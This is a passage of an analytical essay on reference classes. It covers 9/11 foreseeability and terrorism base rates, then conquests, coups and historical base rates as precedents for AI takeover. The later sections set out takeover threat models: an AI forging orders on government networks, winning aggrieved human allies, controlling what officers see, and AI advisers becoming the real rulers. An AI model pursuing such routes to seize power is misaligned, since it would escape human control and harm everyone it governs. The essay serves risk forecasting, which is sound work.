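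The other cases at level 4 never got as far as an attempt. In 1995 Abdul Hakim Murad, who had plotted to bomb airliners flying from Asia, told Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In 1998 American intelligence received one report that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center and another of a plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city. Nobody could corroborate either report. An official at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thought the Libyan plot improbable because the group had no aircraft with enough range. In 1999 FAA analysts listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the things al Qaeda might attempt. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon, but dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from their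 main scenario, a war in Korea.

Whether level 4 has precedents therefore depends on what counts as an earlier case. If only completed attacks count, terrorists had carried out almost none. Japanese pilots deliberately crashed into American ships in the Second World War, but they count only if the description leaves out who the attackers are. If plans and rumours also count, there were at least half a dozen precedents. A completed attack shows that a method can work, whereas a rumour shows only that somebody has thought of it, though that may be enough for a defender deciding what to prepare for.

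### What the officials and the Commission meant

Condoleezza Rice, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, gave the best-known version of the first verdict to reporters on 16 May 2002. According to the White House's *National Security Advisor Holds Press Briefing* (2002), she did not think "anybody could have predicted" that the attackers would fly one plane into the World Trade Center and another into the Pentagon, or that they would use a hijacked airplane as a missile. The first half of her statement is at level 5, where there were no precedents, and the second half is close to level 4, where there were several.

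Rice corrected herself that September. "Somebody did imagine it," she told a reporter who raised the 1998 intelligence, according to the White House's *Remarks by the National Security Advisor Dr. Condoleezza Rice* (2002). She had not seen that intelligence before the attacks, and she asked how anyone would have weighed it against hundreds of reports about car bombs. In 2004 she told the Commission, in testimony printed by the Los Angeles Times as *'There Was No Silver Bullet'*, that to the best of her knowledge nobody had briefed the White House on this kind of analysis. This claim is much narrower than her first, because it concerns what reached a few people rather than what anybody could have predicted.

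Small details can decide whether such statements are true. Cincotta (2002), in *Cheney, Rice Respond to Past and Present Terrorist Threats*, reports that Rice and Vice President Dick Cheney both said no intelligence had anticipated the use of hijacked planes against the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. The Libyan report had mentioned a plane and the World Trade Center, so the statement is consistent with that report only because it specifies hijacked planes and includes the Pentagon as a target.

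The 9/11 Commission described the attacks in more general terms, treating the kind of vehicle as a minor detail. Al Qaeda and other groups had already used trucks and a boat for suicide attacks, so the Commission did not think the move to planes far-fetched. It concluded that the possibility was "imaginable, and imagined."

The Commission blamed a failure of imagination because no agency had worked through the idea of such an attack, although people had imagined it. After the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, intelligence analysts spent decades developing a procedure for avoiding another. It required them to think about how an enemy might attack, identify signs of preparation, collect intelligence on those signs, and arrange defences. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never did this for attacks using aircraft. The Commission believed that analysts who tried would soon have noticed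 that terrorists had never had a suicide attacker who could fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been an obvious sign to watch for.

Such signs appeared in the summer of 2001. In July the FBI's Phoenix office reported that possible terrorists were interested in flight training, and in August agents arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behaviour at a Minnesota flight school had aroused suspicion. The director of the CIA received a briefing on the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly," but the briefing had no effect on the warnings the government issued.

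Rice's claim about the particular targets and the Commission's claim about the general method can both be true. The Commission's description was more useful before the event because it gave investigators something to look for. The level 5 description implied more, but only the plotters could use it.

### Ranking attacks by deaths

Few people expected an attack to kill thousands. Even Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, who had pressed the government for months to take al Qaeda more seriously, wrote of hundreds of deaths when he asked national security adviser Condoleezza Rice, a week before the attacks, to imagine the day after a strike. He complained that some colleagues treated the group as a nuisance that killed about twenty Americans every 18 to 24 months. Their figure was a reasonable summary of the past, since al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than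 50 Americans before 2001, by the 9/11 Commission's count.

An average like this is a poor guide when the numbers are very uneven. Most deadly terrorist attacks kill a few people, but a small number kill hundreds. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked how surprising the death toll of September 11 was, given all the other recorded attacks.

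They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks around the world from 1968 to 2007. They removed the New York attack, which it recorded as 2,749 deaths, and fitted a curve to the rest. The largest remaining attack, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500 people in 2007. Among attacks that killed at least 10, a curve called a power law fitted well. It makes the share that kill at least *x* people equal to

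(*x*/10)^(−1.4).

Attacks that kill ten times as many people are therefore about 25 times as rare. For 2,749 deaths the formula gives about 1 in 2,600. The database has 994 attacks that killed at least 10 people, so the expected number at least as large as September 11 is 994/2,600, or 0.38. The chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−0.38), which is about 32 per cent.

This simple version treats the exponent as known exactly. For their main estimate, Clauset and Woodard refitted the curve to each of 10,000 random samples of the data, which gave a 30 per cent chance, with a 90 per cent interval from about 20 to 40. Letting the starting point of the curve vary as well raised the estimate to 35 per cent. Two other curves fitted the data about as well but fell faster at the extreme, and these gave 19 and 11 per cent. The published estimates, from 11 to 35 per cent, were all above the 1 per cent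 threshold below which Clauset and Woodard had suggested calling an event statistically unlikely, so they concluded that the size of the attack was not an anomaly.

New records in a heavy-tailed distribution often exceed old ones by a wide margin, so the New York attack can fit the same distribution as other attacks even though it killed more than five times as many people as the next largest. Under the fitted power law, an attack that kills at least 500 people has about a 38 per cent chance of killing at least 1,000, and about a 9 per cent chance of killing 2,749 or more.

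The calculation assumes that the size of each attack is drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, notes that several statisticians questioned this assumption in published comments. One comment, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), called the fit remarkable but pointed out that the sizes could follow the same curve even if the attacks were not independent. Clauset and Woodard agree that the assumption would be foolish for small regions or very long periods, and defend it only for the whole world over a few decades.

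They also repeated the estimate for narrower classes and with a second database.

| Attacks used | Estimated chance of at least one attack this large |
|---|---|
| All deadly attacks | 11–35% |
| Attacks before 1998, which are mainly international | 48% |
| Attacks in economically developed countries | 3% |
| The same countries, using only attacks that killed at least 10 | 23% |
| All deadly attacks, with a separate curve for each type of weapon | 56% |
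| A second database, with a broader definition of terrorism | 53% |

Clauset and Woodard call their conclusion robust because all these figures are above 1 per cent. That is fair if the question is whether the attack was a statistical outlier, but the difference between 3 and 56 per cent would matter much more to an insurer setting a premium. Two of the estimates also conflict. The table gives a probability of 48 per cent for an attack of this size by foreigners and at most 35 per cent for one by anyone, but the second category includes the first, so it must be at least as likely. The margins of error overlap, so the conflict may be due to chance.

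Even the type of weapon is open to interpretation. The hijackers took over the planes with knives, and burning jet fuel helped to bring down the towers. Clauset and Woodard estimate the probability of an attack this large at 0.9 per cent for knives and 14 per cent for fire. By the 1 per cent standard, September 11 is therefore statistically unlikely if it is classed as a knife attack but not if it is classed as a fire attack.

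How much deadlier the attack was than earlier ones depends on the definition of terrorism. The second database includes a 1994 massacre of Tutsi refugees in Rwanda, with 1,180 reported deaths, and the first does not. If that massacre is counted, the September 11 attack killed a little over twice as many people as the next deadliest attack.

None of these estimates shows whether the method or the targets were foreseeable. The main calculation uses only each attack's death toll, so it would have given the same answer if a truck bomb in another country had killed 2,749 people. Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that their method ignores who carries out attacks and provides little information about where they occur. An airline could not use their result to decide what to tell its pilots, though a government could use it to decide how large a disaster to plan for.

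### Choosing the level at which a defender can act

One proposed rule is to describe a threat at the level where a defender could act on it. This rule is meant for one of the four questions that a judgment of novelty may help answer, namely whether defenders are prepared. It works quite well when applied to the crews of the hijacked planes.

The useful choice was between describing the plan as an ordinary hijacking and describing it as a suicide hijacking, because the two call for opposite responses. A broader description, such as "terrorists may try to kill many people," would not change what a pilot does. A narrower one, such as "hijackers will crash these four flights into these buildings," would have been enough to ground the planes, but no defender had that information.

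The 9/11 Commission describes an FAA-approved policy, the Common Strategy, which trained American crews for ordinary hijackings. It taught them to accommodate hijackers, land safely and leave the rest to the police or the military. The policy rested on decades of cases. According to the FAA, the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. Relying on that base rate was sensible if the hijackers wanted something and meant to survive, but when hijackers mean to crash the plane, delay only helps them reach the target. The crews were like Venn's consumptive Englishman, for whom two sound sets of records supported opposite decisions.

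In Salmon's terms, hijackings were not a homogeneous class, and one relevant division was whether the hijackers had anywhere to land. In 1999, the FAA's analysts thought a suicide hijacking unlikely because it would give al Qaeda no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Mohammed Atef, a senior al Qaeda leader, reportedly wrote a study that rejected ordinary hijackings because al Qaeda had no friendly country where it could land a plane and negotiate. The Commission was not certain that this study existed. If it did, the FAA was judging al Qaeda by the record of hijackers who, unlike al Qaeda, had somewhere to land and negotiate.

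The rule also explains why stronger cockpit doors would not have been enough. When people proposed them in early 2001, the head of security at the pilots' union replied that he would open even a vault door if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck. In an ordinary hijacking, that might well have been the right choice. The Commission concluded that a reinforced door would have made little difference as long as crews followed the Common Strategy. The doors and the instructions had to change together, and the reason for both changes was that hijackers might intend to crash the plane. Neither change depended on the intended target, so a description for this purpose could leave the target out.

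Military procedures had the same weakness. According to the 9/11 Commission, if the Pentagon approved a request for help with a hijacking, a fighter was to follow five miles behind the airliner and watch it. On the fourth plane, passengers learned by phone what had happened at the World Trade Center, voted on what to do, and attacked the hijackers at 9:57, just over an hour after the first crash. They had taken that morning's events as precedents and stopped treating their situation as an ordinary hijacking.

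Under this rule, the right level of description depends on the defender, which is a problem only if we expect one level to be right for everyone. For the FBI, the useful description was extremists learning to fly large jets. For New York's firefighters, it was a fire high in a tower with people trapped above it, whatever had started it.

More seriously, many descriptions would have passed the test before the attacks. Clarke told the Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands, of threat reports. Defenders could have acted on many of these. In the summer of 2001 alone, the FAA warned airlines about explosives in an airport terminal, ordinary hijackings, and weapons disguised as phones, key chains and pens. It considered bombs on planes a greater danger than hijacking, partly because nobody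 had hijacked a domestic flight in a decade. In 1997 a presidential commission on aviation security had also concentrated on bombs. It warned about surface-to-air missiles but did not mention suicide hijackings.

The cockpit stands out among these possibilities because we know what happened. Suppose analysts in 2000 had listed 200 plausible methods of attack, and defending against each would have cost $100 million. Defending against all of them would have cost $20 billion, so someone would have had to decide which were most likely. That requires base rates, and therefore a choice of reference classes, which the rule was supposed to settle. Judged by the record of earlier hijackings, a suicide hijacking would have ranked near the bottom.

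The Commission recognised the danger of hindsight, but replied in part that some precautions were cheap or already overdue. Telling crews that hijackers might want to crash the plane would have cost far less than changing the country's air defences, which the Commission admitted would have been hard to justify before any such attack. But even a cheap precaution against hijackers can do harm in a related class of cases, those in which a pilot crashes the plane deliberately. In 1999 an EgyptAir airliner crashed off Massachusetts, most plausibly because one of its own pilots had flown it into the sea. A locked cockpit door doesn't stop a pilot from doing this, and may keep out the people who could. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a French mountainside, killing all 150 people on board.

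Defenders can rely less on describing an attack correctly by choosing measures that work against many kinds of attack. A list of people barred from flying does not require anyone to guess what they would do on board. On September 11 the FAA's list had 12 names, while a State Department list of known and suspected terrorists had about 60,000. Even so, the Commission doubted that watchlisting the two hijackers the CIA had already identified would have prevented the attacks by itself. Al Qaeda had adapted when some of its recruits failed to get into the United States.

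## Conquests and coups as precedents for an AI takeover

The best-known precedents for an AI takeover include the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru and a Portuguese campaign in the Indian Ocean. The history of conquest is skewed towards successes. Most people have heard of the two Spanish conquests, but few could name a Spanish expedition that failed. Defenders against suicide hijackings had the opposite problem before September 2001, when they had plenty of rumours but almost no completed attacks to learn from.

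### Three small forces

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that a small AI system taking over the world is less far-fetched than people often think, because small groups of Europeans conquered large regions in a few years with only modest advantages.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés took its emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, and ruled through him until the city rose and drove the Spaniards out. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies and won. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor in an ambush at a meeting, and gave orders through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually commanded about a thousand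 Europeans, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. In several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

The conquerors also fought among themselves and knew little about the places they invaded. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and he had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo attributes the conquerors' success to better, though not overwhelmingly better, technology and to greater skill in strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks came from experience.

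Kokotajlo was answering other AI researchers, including Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. As he understood their view, an AI system could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined. To get that much power, it would have to start out very powerful, as a large country does, or grow much faster than the rest of the world for a while. AI could grow that fast if it began to improve itself rapidly in one place, but they expected any such progress to be spread more widely.

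Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs is a good counterexample to the view that gaining power quickly requires a leap in technology. His side grew from 500 men to at least 81,000 in two years through alliances, without any such leap. The conquest is a weaker counterexample to the idea that a takeover needs superior power in the end. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors at the final battle, so his army may have been the larger one by then.

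Kokotajlo's main claim is only that such conquests are "occasionally possible," which he can support without a base rate. Estimating how likely they are would require a base rate and an understanding of what made these three succeed.

### Disease, disorder and the meaning of success

Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that Old World diseases were mainly responsible for the European conquests in the Americas. In Peru, an epidemic had killed the emperor Huayna Capac in the 1520s, and two of his sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro exploited. A small force's victory over an empire already weakened by disease and civil war is a poor precedent for an AI system facing a society without such weaknesses.

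Kokotajlo replied that the odds were too uneven for disease to explain the invaders' victory. If they beat a region 10,000 times as strong as they were, and disease had removed 90 per cent of its strength, they still beat one 1,000 times as strong. His critics answered that a state can lose far more than 90 per cent of its power when 90 per cent of its people die, because nobody is left to pass on orders or bring in the harvest. If it loses 99.9 per cent, it is only 10 times as strong as the invaders. The death toll was also in dispute, but even people who agree on it can disagree about how uneven the odds were, because they have different ideas of what makes a state powerful.

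The timing of events in Mexico supports Kokotajlo's argument. Smallpox reached the Aztecs in 1520, after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and made his most important alliance, with the city of Tlaxcala. For a while Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption," but he withdrew the condition after reading three long history books. The condition would not have ruled out much anyway, since civil wars and revolts are common. But a forecaster would also have had to estimate how likely the world is to be in such a state when an AI system attempts a takeover, or how easily the system could cause it.

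His other reply was that Afonso succeeded without any plague or civil war. But Afonso was trying to take and hold ports, not to conquer whole empires. If the outcome is "a small force seizes territory from much larger powers," his success shows that disease is unnecessary, but if it is "a small force takes over an empire," his campaigns don't count, and both remaining cases had epidemics. Malacca falls somewhere in between, because it was an independent city-state with far more people than Afonso had soldiers. Which cases count as precedents therefore depends on how broadly the outcome is described, as well as the plan.

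### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo considered the objection that he had cherry-picked his examples. He argued that three such conquerors from one small region in one short period could hardly be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors' successes were not a few among many failures. He also reported a small test of his argument: he had never heard of Afonso before the morning he began writing, but predicted from the other two cases that a third must exist, and then found him.

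That test could only find another success, because he was looking for one. A fairer test would be to take a list of expeditions and predict the result of each. Historians have written about several that went badly. Andrés Reséndez follows the survivors of one in *A Land So Strange* (2007), Charles Hudson reconstructs another in *Knights of Spain, Warriors of the Sun* (1997), and Inga Clendinnen describes the long struggle for Yucatán in *Ambivalent Conquests* (1987).

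| Leader | Place and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Francisco Hernández de Córdoba | Yucatán, 1517 | Maya fighters killed about half of his roughly 110 men, and he died of his wounds |
| Juan Ponce de León | Florida, 1521 | Calusa fighters drove off the colonists and fatally wounded him |
| Pánfilo de Narváez | Florida, 1528 | About 300 men marched inland; four eventually reached Mexico |
| Francisco de Montejo | Yucatán, 1527–28 and 1531–35 | He withdrew both times |
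| Hernando de Soto | South-eastern North America, 1539–43 | He died on the way, and about half of more than 600 men came back, having conquered nothing |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Aden, 1513 | The defenders beat off his assault |

All three of Kokotajlo's cases succeeded. Adding these six rows lowers the success rate to three out of nine. Neither figure is a real base rate, because both lists include only expeditions that somebody thought worth remembering. Kokotajlo could answer that Spaniards conquered the two largest empires in the Americas, the Aztec and the Inca, at the first serious attempt. That is true, but the class "attempts on an American empire of millions" has only those two members.

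The failures are most useful for testing explanations. De Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, and Montejo had sailed to Mexico with Cortés. They had the weapons and experience that Kokotajlo thinks explain the successes. The reinforcements sent to Peru during the rebellion of Manco Inca, the Spaniards' former puppet ruler, had them too, but by Kokotajlo's account Manco wiped out four columns of them.

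De Soto and Montejo had no empire to capture. In Yucatán and the American south-east, many separate rulers held power, so taking one hostage gave the invaders little control over the rest. In Peru, people kept obeying the emperor's orders while Pizarro held him prisoner. A large, centralized state may therefore have been easier to take over than many small ones, even though it had far more soldiers. If so, comparing the sizes of the two sides was never a good way to judge how surprising these conquests were. The plan to forge orders on a government's network relies on the same weakness, because it works only if officials carry out whatever orders arrive through the usual channel.

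### The fall of Tenochtitlan as an uprising

Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) disputes the account in which a handful of Spaniards defeated an empire. Restall considers native disunity and disease indispensable to the Spanish victory. Ross Hassig, in *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest* (1994), describes a war in which Tlaxcala and other cities pursued their own aims. Spanish guns, crossbows and horsemen could break an enemy line, and the much larger native forces then attacked through the gap.

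By Kokotajlo's figures, Spaniards made up between one in 80 and one in 200 of the army at the final assault. The conquest can therefore also be described as an alliance of rivals and rebellious subject cities overthrowing Tenochtitlan with help from about a thousand foreigners. Described that way, it is no longer surprising, because rebels have often won with foreign help. Nobody concludes from those cases that the foreigners could have conquered the country by themselves.

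The new description leaves out that the Spaniards then broke their treaties with their allies and ended up ruling them, which foreign helpers seldom manage. Gaining this control took much longer than the fall of the capital. More Spaniards kept arriving, and later epidemics killed a large part of the native population. In Peru, Spanish dominance was complete only in 1572, forty years after Pizarro came. A takeover, as defined earlier, requires lasting control, so the famous speed of these conquests describes the collapse of the old governments more than the takeover itself.

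Kokotajlo accepts that the conquest of Mexico depended heavily on diplomacy and thinks this makes an AI takeover easier to imagine. He pictures a war between two groups of humans, one with AI advisers, rather than a war between humans and robots. The group with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers. Mexico is a reasonable precedent for the first half of this story. It is also a precedent for the second half, but the Spanish became the real rulers more slowly and depended on a stream of settlers. An AI system might be able to use extra copies of itself instead of settlers, if it kept control of enough computers.

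### Coups, where someone counted the failures

Coups are more recent than these conquests and much more numerous, and researchers have recorded the failed ones too. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists into 2,141 candidate events, checked them against news reports, and kept 457.

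Powell and Thyne have updated the list ever since. *By The Numbers*, from the US broadcaster Voice of America, gives their totals up to October 2023. They have since tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced that substantial revisions will follow. The *Coup d'État Project*, a rival count from the Cline Center at the University of Illinois, uses a broader definition and also lists conspiracies that never became attempts.

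| Source and period | Events | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |
| Powell and Thyne, 1950 to October 2023 | 492 | 245 | 49.8% |
| Cline Center, 1945 to early 2026, without conspiracies | 880 | 472 | 54% |
| Cline Center, the same period, with conspiracies | 1,161 | 472 | 41% |

About half of coup attempts succeed, which is much more than most people would guess, and that rate hardly changed in Powell and Thyne's data between 2010 and 2023. But it varies a good deal within the class. In Africa, by VOA's figures, 8 of 22 attempts succeeded in the 2000s and 9 of 14 between 2020 and 2023.

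Whether to count conspiracies depends on who is using the success rate. Someone about to join a plot should count them, because a plotter arrested before acting has failed. Powell and Thyne have a good reason to leave them out, since governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. Neither approach captures plots abandoned before anyone found out. The rate also covers only people who went ahead, many of whom had waited for a favourable moment, so it would mislead anyone who applied it to a plotter acting at a random time.

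Powell and Thyne's definition excludes every takeover discussed so far. Cortés was a foreigner, and they exclude takeovers led by foreign forces, such as the fall of the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin in 1979, in which Tanzania's army was the main actor. They also exclude rebellions, so the fall of Tenochtitlan would not count even if it were called an uprising. The plan in which an AI system forges government orders does not meet the definition because the system is outside the state, acts in secret, and leaves the country's leaders in office. The seven-day rule also requires much less than lasting control. The officers who seized power in Mauritania in 2005 count as successful, even though they later held elections and barred members of the military from running.

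A forecaster who applies the success rate for coups to an AI takeover therefore has to loosen the strict definition of a coup that Powell and Thyne used to calculate it. A looser definition would include rebellions, invasions and secret infiltration, for which they calculated no success rate. The countries involved also differ. Powell told VOA that coups have become increasingly limited to the world's poorest countries, whereas the takeovers that worry AI researchers usually involve the richest and best-armed ones.

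Recent work on AI and coups mostly uses this history differently. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about people who use AI to seize power, and it draws on past coups to work out what a coup requires. Plotters have always needed many others to cooperate or at least stand aside, and a soldier who refuses to fire can ruin the plan. If AI systems loyal to one leader replaced soldiers and officials, that obstacle would disappear. The podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025) also begins with how people stage coups without AI.

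On this argument, the old success rate is a poor guide to the future, because AI would change one of the conditions that produced it. The argument also covers cases that Powell and Thyne exclude, such as a president who uses loyal AI systems to take unlawful powers. One comment on the paper connects such coups to takeovers by AI itself, because people who seize power this way have to trust their AI systems and would have few humans left to keep those systems in check.

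### A catalogue of precedents

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, by the economist James Miller (2026), covers a much wider range of cases. It lists historical analogies for thirteen ways artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could go wrong. The part on takeover includes Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese, as well as the Norman conquest of England, the Bolshevik revolution, the East India Company, rabbits in Australia, and Sam Altman's return as head of OpenAI five days after its board dismissed him in 2023.

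Miller wants to show that fears about superintelligence follow familiar patterns and are not mere fantasy. The catalogue does this well for particular steps in a takeover. The East India Company, for example, started as a trading firm and ended up collecting taxes and commanding an army, so an organization with narrow commercial aims can come to govern a country.

The catalogue is much weaker evidence about how often the more capable side takes control. It lists successes, and it is hard to say which side was more capable without looking at who won. The Bolsheviks seem better organized than their rivals partly because they took Petrograd, but only a few months earlier they had been on the losing side of an uprising there. Several of the successes Miller lists did not last. Napoleon's enemies eventually removed him, and Roman senators murdered Julius Caesar.

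The examples also worked in very different ways. Rabbits overran Australia by breeding. Altman came back because most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. Both cases fit the description "a newcomer or insider becomes impossible to remove," but a defence against one would be useless against the other.

### Grouping cases by their causes

One way to avoid such a mixture is to put two cases in the same class only when the same causes produce the outcome in both. Under this rule, details such as Cortés's nationality can be ignored, and an AI system can share a class with human conquerors, so the class need not be empty just because no AI system has attempted a takeover. The table lists causes that historians and political scientists have proposed for conquests and coups, with an assessment of whether an AI system would have each one.

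| Proposed cause | Past example | Could an AI system have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Allies with grievances of their own | Tlaxcala's war against Tenochtitlan | Yes, if it can reach such people and win their trust |
| Control of the ruler or of the channels for orders | Pizarro's captive emperor | Yes, if it can break into the right networks |
| Soldiers who join in or stand aside | Most successful coups | Only by persuading or deceiving them, or if machines have replaced them |
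| Better weapons | Spanish steel and horses | Not at first, except for software |
| Immunity to a disease that kills its opponents | Mexico and Peru | Yes, though it may need living people to keep the electricity on |
| Experience of similar campaigns | Pizarro, who had Cortés's example | It can read about them but has not taken part in any |

Some of these causes would plausibly apply to an AI system and others would not, so whether it belongs in the same class as Cortés depends on which causes mattered most. If the main cause was disease, the class consists of invasions of populations without immunity, and an AI system belongs in it only if it can start an epidemic. Barnett drew roughly that conclusion and suggested studying engineered pandemics instead. If weapons mattered most, the class consists of wars between very unequal armies. The military historian John Guilmartin, in a 1991 essay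 on the conquest of Peru, strongly emphasized steel weapons and horses, an advantage that an AI system without a body would not have.

Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' cunning came from experience, and he grants that no AI system would have experience of taking over the world. He suggests that greater intelligence might have the same effect, and his explanation puts an AI system in the same class as the conquerors only if it would. His suggestion may be right, but none of the three conquests tests it, because nobody has suggested that Cortés was much more intelligent than his opponents.

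Coups raise the same difficulty, though they are far better documented. Katz (2026), in *Durable, Fickle, or Irrelevant?*, quotes two scholars of revolution, Crane Brinton and Timothy Wickham-Crowley, who thought governments fall to their attackers only after losing control of their armed forces, and that the soldiers' loyalty is decisive. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on interviews with participants in Ghana's coups, argues instead that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another, so they join whichever side they expect to win. In this account, plotters seize the radio station to make their victory look certain.

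These theories place the AI system that forges orders in different reference classes. If loyalty decides whether a coup succeeds, the system resembles a plotter with no troops and belongs with the failed conspiracies. It belongs with the successful ones if expectations are decisive, because it controls what officers see and hear, which is what successful plotters fought for. The rule can't be used to choose between these classes until someone has settled on a theory of why coups succeed.

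Past coups can help decide between the theories. Researchers could look at how often plotters won when they controlled broadcasting but commanded few troops. Even a clear result would come mostly from countries where one station reached everyone and people had no other way to check its reports. In July 2016, rebel soldiers in Turkey made a presenter on the state broadcaster read out their declaration. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then made a video call to a private channel, where a presenter held the phone up to the camera, and he asked people to go out into the streets. The coup had collapsed by morning.

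## Estimating the risk of AI catastrophe from past events

A forecaster who cannot find one satisfactory reference class for an AI takeover can try several and compare the results. Zach Freitas-Groff did this in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than people at most kinds of thinking. He estimated how likely such a system would be to cause human extinction, and what share of the resources now available to people it would gain control of.

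Depending on how he combined the classes, he estimated the chance of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and AI's share of current human resources at between 5 and 60 per cent. He called the exercise rough and offered the numbers as a starting point for further adjustment.

### Six classes

The table gives Freitas-Groff's weighted average for each class over the first fifty years of superhuman AI, with the range of his estimates in brackets.

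| Class | Cases | Chance of extinction | Share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dominant species | Humans, other primates, mammals brought to islands | 6.7% (0–67%) | 6% (near 0–50%) |
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks | 0.005% (0–0.06%) | |
| Organisations | Governments and companies | | 20% (5–50%) |
| Earlier inventions | Technologies that could have seemed dangerous or important | 3.9% (0.6–6.3%) | 14% (1–18%) |
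| Existing AI systems | Recorded accidents, forecasts of automation | 0.07% (0–0.1%) | 31% (34–69%) |
| Defective products | Cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% (near 0–59%) | |

The estimates for new species all use the same extinctions, but they depend heavily on how the class is defined. About half of all species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths) died out soon after humans arrived, so the base rate for "the arrival of humans" is 50 per cent. Humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions that the other seven had caused, so the rate for "the arrival of a great ape" is one-eighth of that, or 6.25 per cent. Humans are also one of about 450 species of primate, which gives 0.11 per cent for "the arrival of a primate".

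Freitas-Groff concluded that only the human record alone supports a high chance of extinction. Averaging it with the records of gorillas and lemurs makes sense if any fairly clever newcomer might be dangerous, but less sense if the danger begins only above a level of intelligence that superhuman AI would exceed and gorillas do not. The human record also varies by region. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62 to 80 per cent of megafauna died out, compared with 11 to 26 per cent in Africa and Eurasia. A forecaster who uses these figures therefore has to decide whether AI will arrive suddenly or gradually.

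The estimates for defective products also vary enormously, because "defect" can mean almost anything. Manufacturers eventually recalled 58.5 per cent of car models, while Freitas-Groff put the chance of dying from recalled meat at about 2 in 10 billion. He considered defective products and existing AI systems the least informative classes. Too few people had died in AI accidents for him to fit a reliable curve, and every curve he tried failed the statistical tests.

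For resources, Freitas-Groff counted work that machines could do as work that AI controls, so his figures are not probabilities of a takeover as defined earlier. A company that automates its accounts still controls them. For inventions, he used the chance that a major one transforms the world, which is different from both automation and takeover. The calculations also seem to contain an error, since the average for existing AI systems is lower than the lowest estimate in its range. His conclusion that AI control of resources is much more likely than extinction is plausible, but the 5 to 60 per cent range mixes several kinds of quantity.

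### Counting dangerous inventions

Freitas-Groff estimated the risk from inventions by going through a list of historic ones and picking out those that might have seemed capable of causing something like extinction. None had done so, which makes the plain base rate zero. But the rate would also have been zero after a single harmless invention, which would have been too little evidence to conclude that inventions were safe.

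Statisticians avoid this by starting with a prior, which is an estimate made before seeing the data. Freitas-Groff used one called Beta(0.5, 0.5). It works as if he had already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After *n* inventions and *s* extinctions, the estimated chance of extinction from the next invention is

(*s* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1).

With no extinctions, the estimate is 0.5/(*n* + 1), so it depends only on *n*. Freitas-Groff counted *n* in three ways. The values of *n* below are inferred from his percentages.

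| What counts as one invention | *n* | Estimated chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| A past technology, with the number estimated from the share of today's emerging technologies that seem dangerous | about 7 | 6.3% |
| A broad category of dangerous inventions | about 9 | 5.0% |
| Each dangerous invention separately | about 81 | 0.6% |

The highest estimate is about ten times the lowest, although nobody has disputed the historical facts. Treating the hydrogen bomb as a new invention rather than an improved atomic bomb gives a lower estimate of the risk from AI, even though that choice has nothing to do with AI.

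The estimate also depends on the prior. A common alternative, Beta(1, 1), treats every possible extinction rate as equally likely at the start and gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2). That is 9.1 per cent for nine categories and 1.2 per cent for 81 inventions, roughly double the earlier figures. Both priors give 50 per cent when *n* is zero, which is very high for a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Freitas-Groff therefore suggested treating these results as something like an upper limit.

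Nine harmless categories are weak evidence. If each had carried a 40 per cent risk of extinction, there would have been a 1 per cent chance of surviving all nine. With 81 inventions, a risk of only 5.5 per cent each would leave the same chance. The record is also a biased sample, like Judge Weinstein's data on couriers, which covered only those who had been caught. Anyone who counts dangerous inventions belongs to a species that survived them, so no such count could include an extinction.

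### The outside view and its critics

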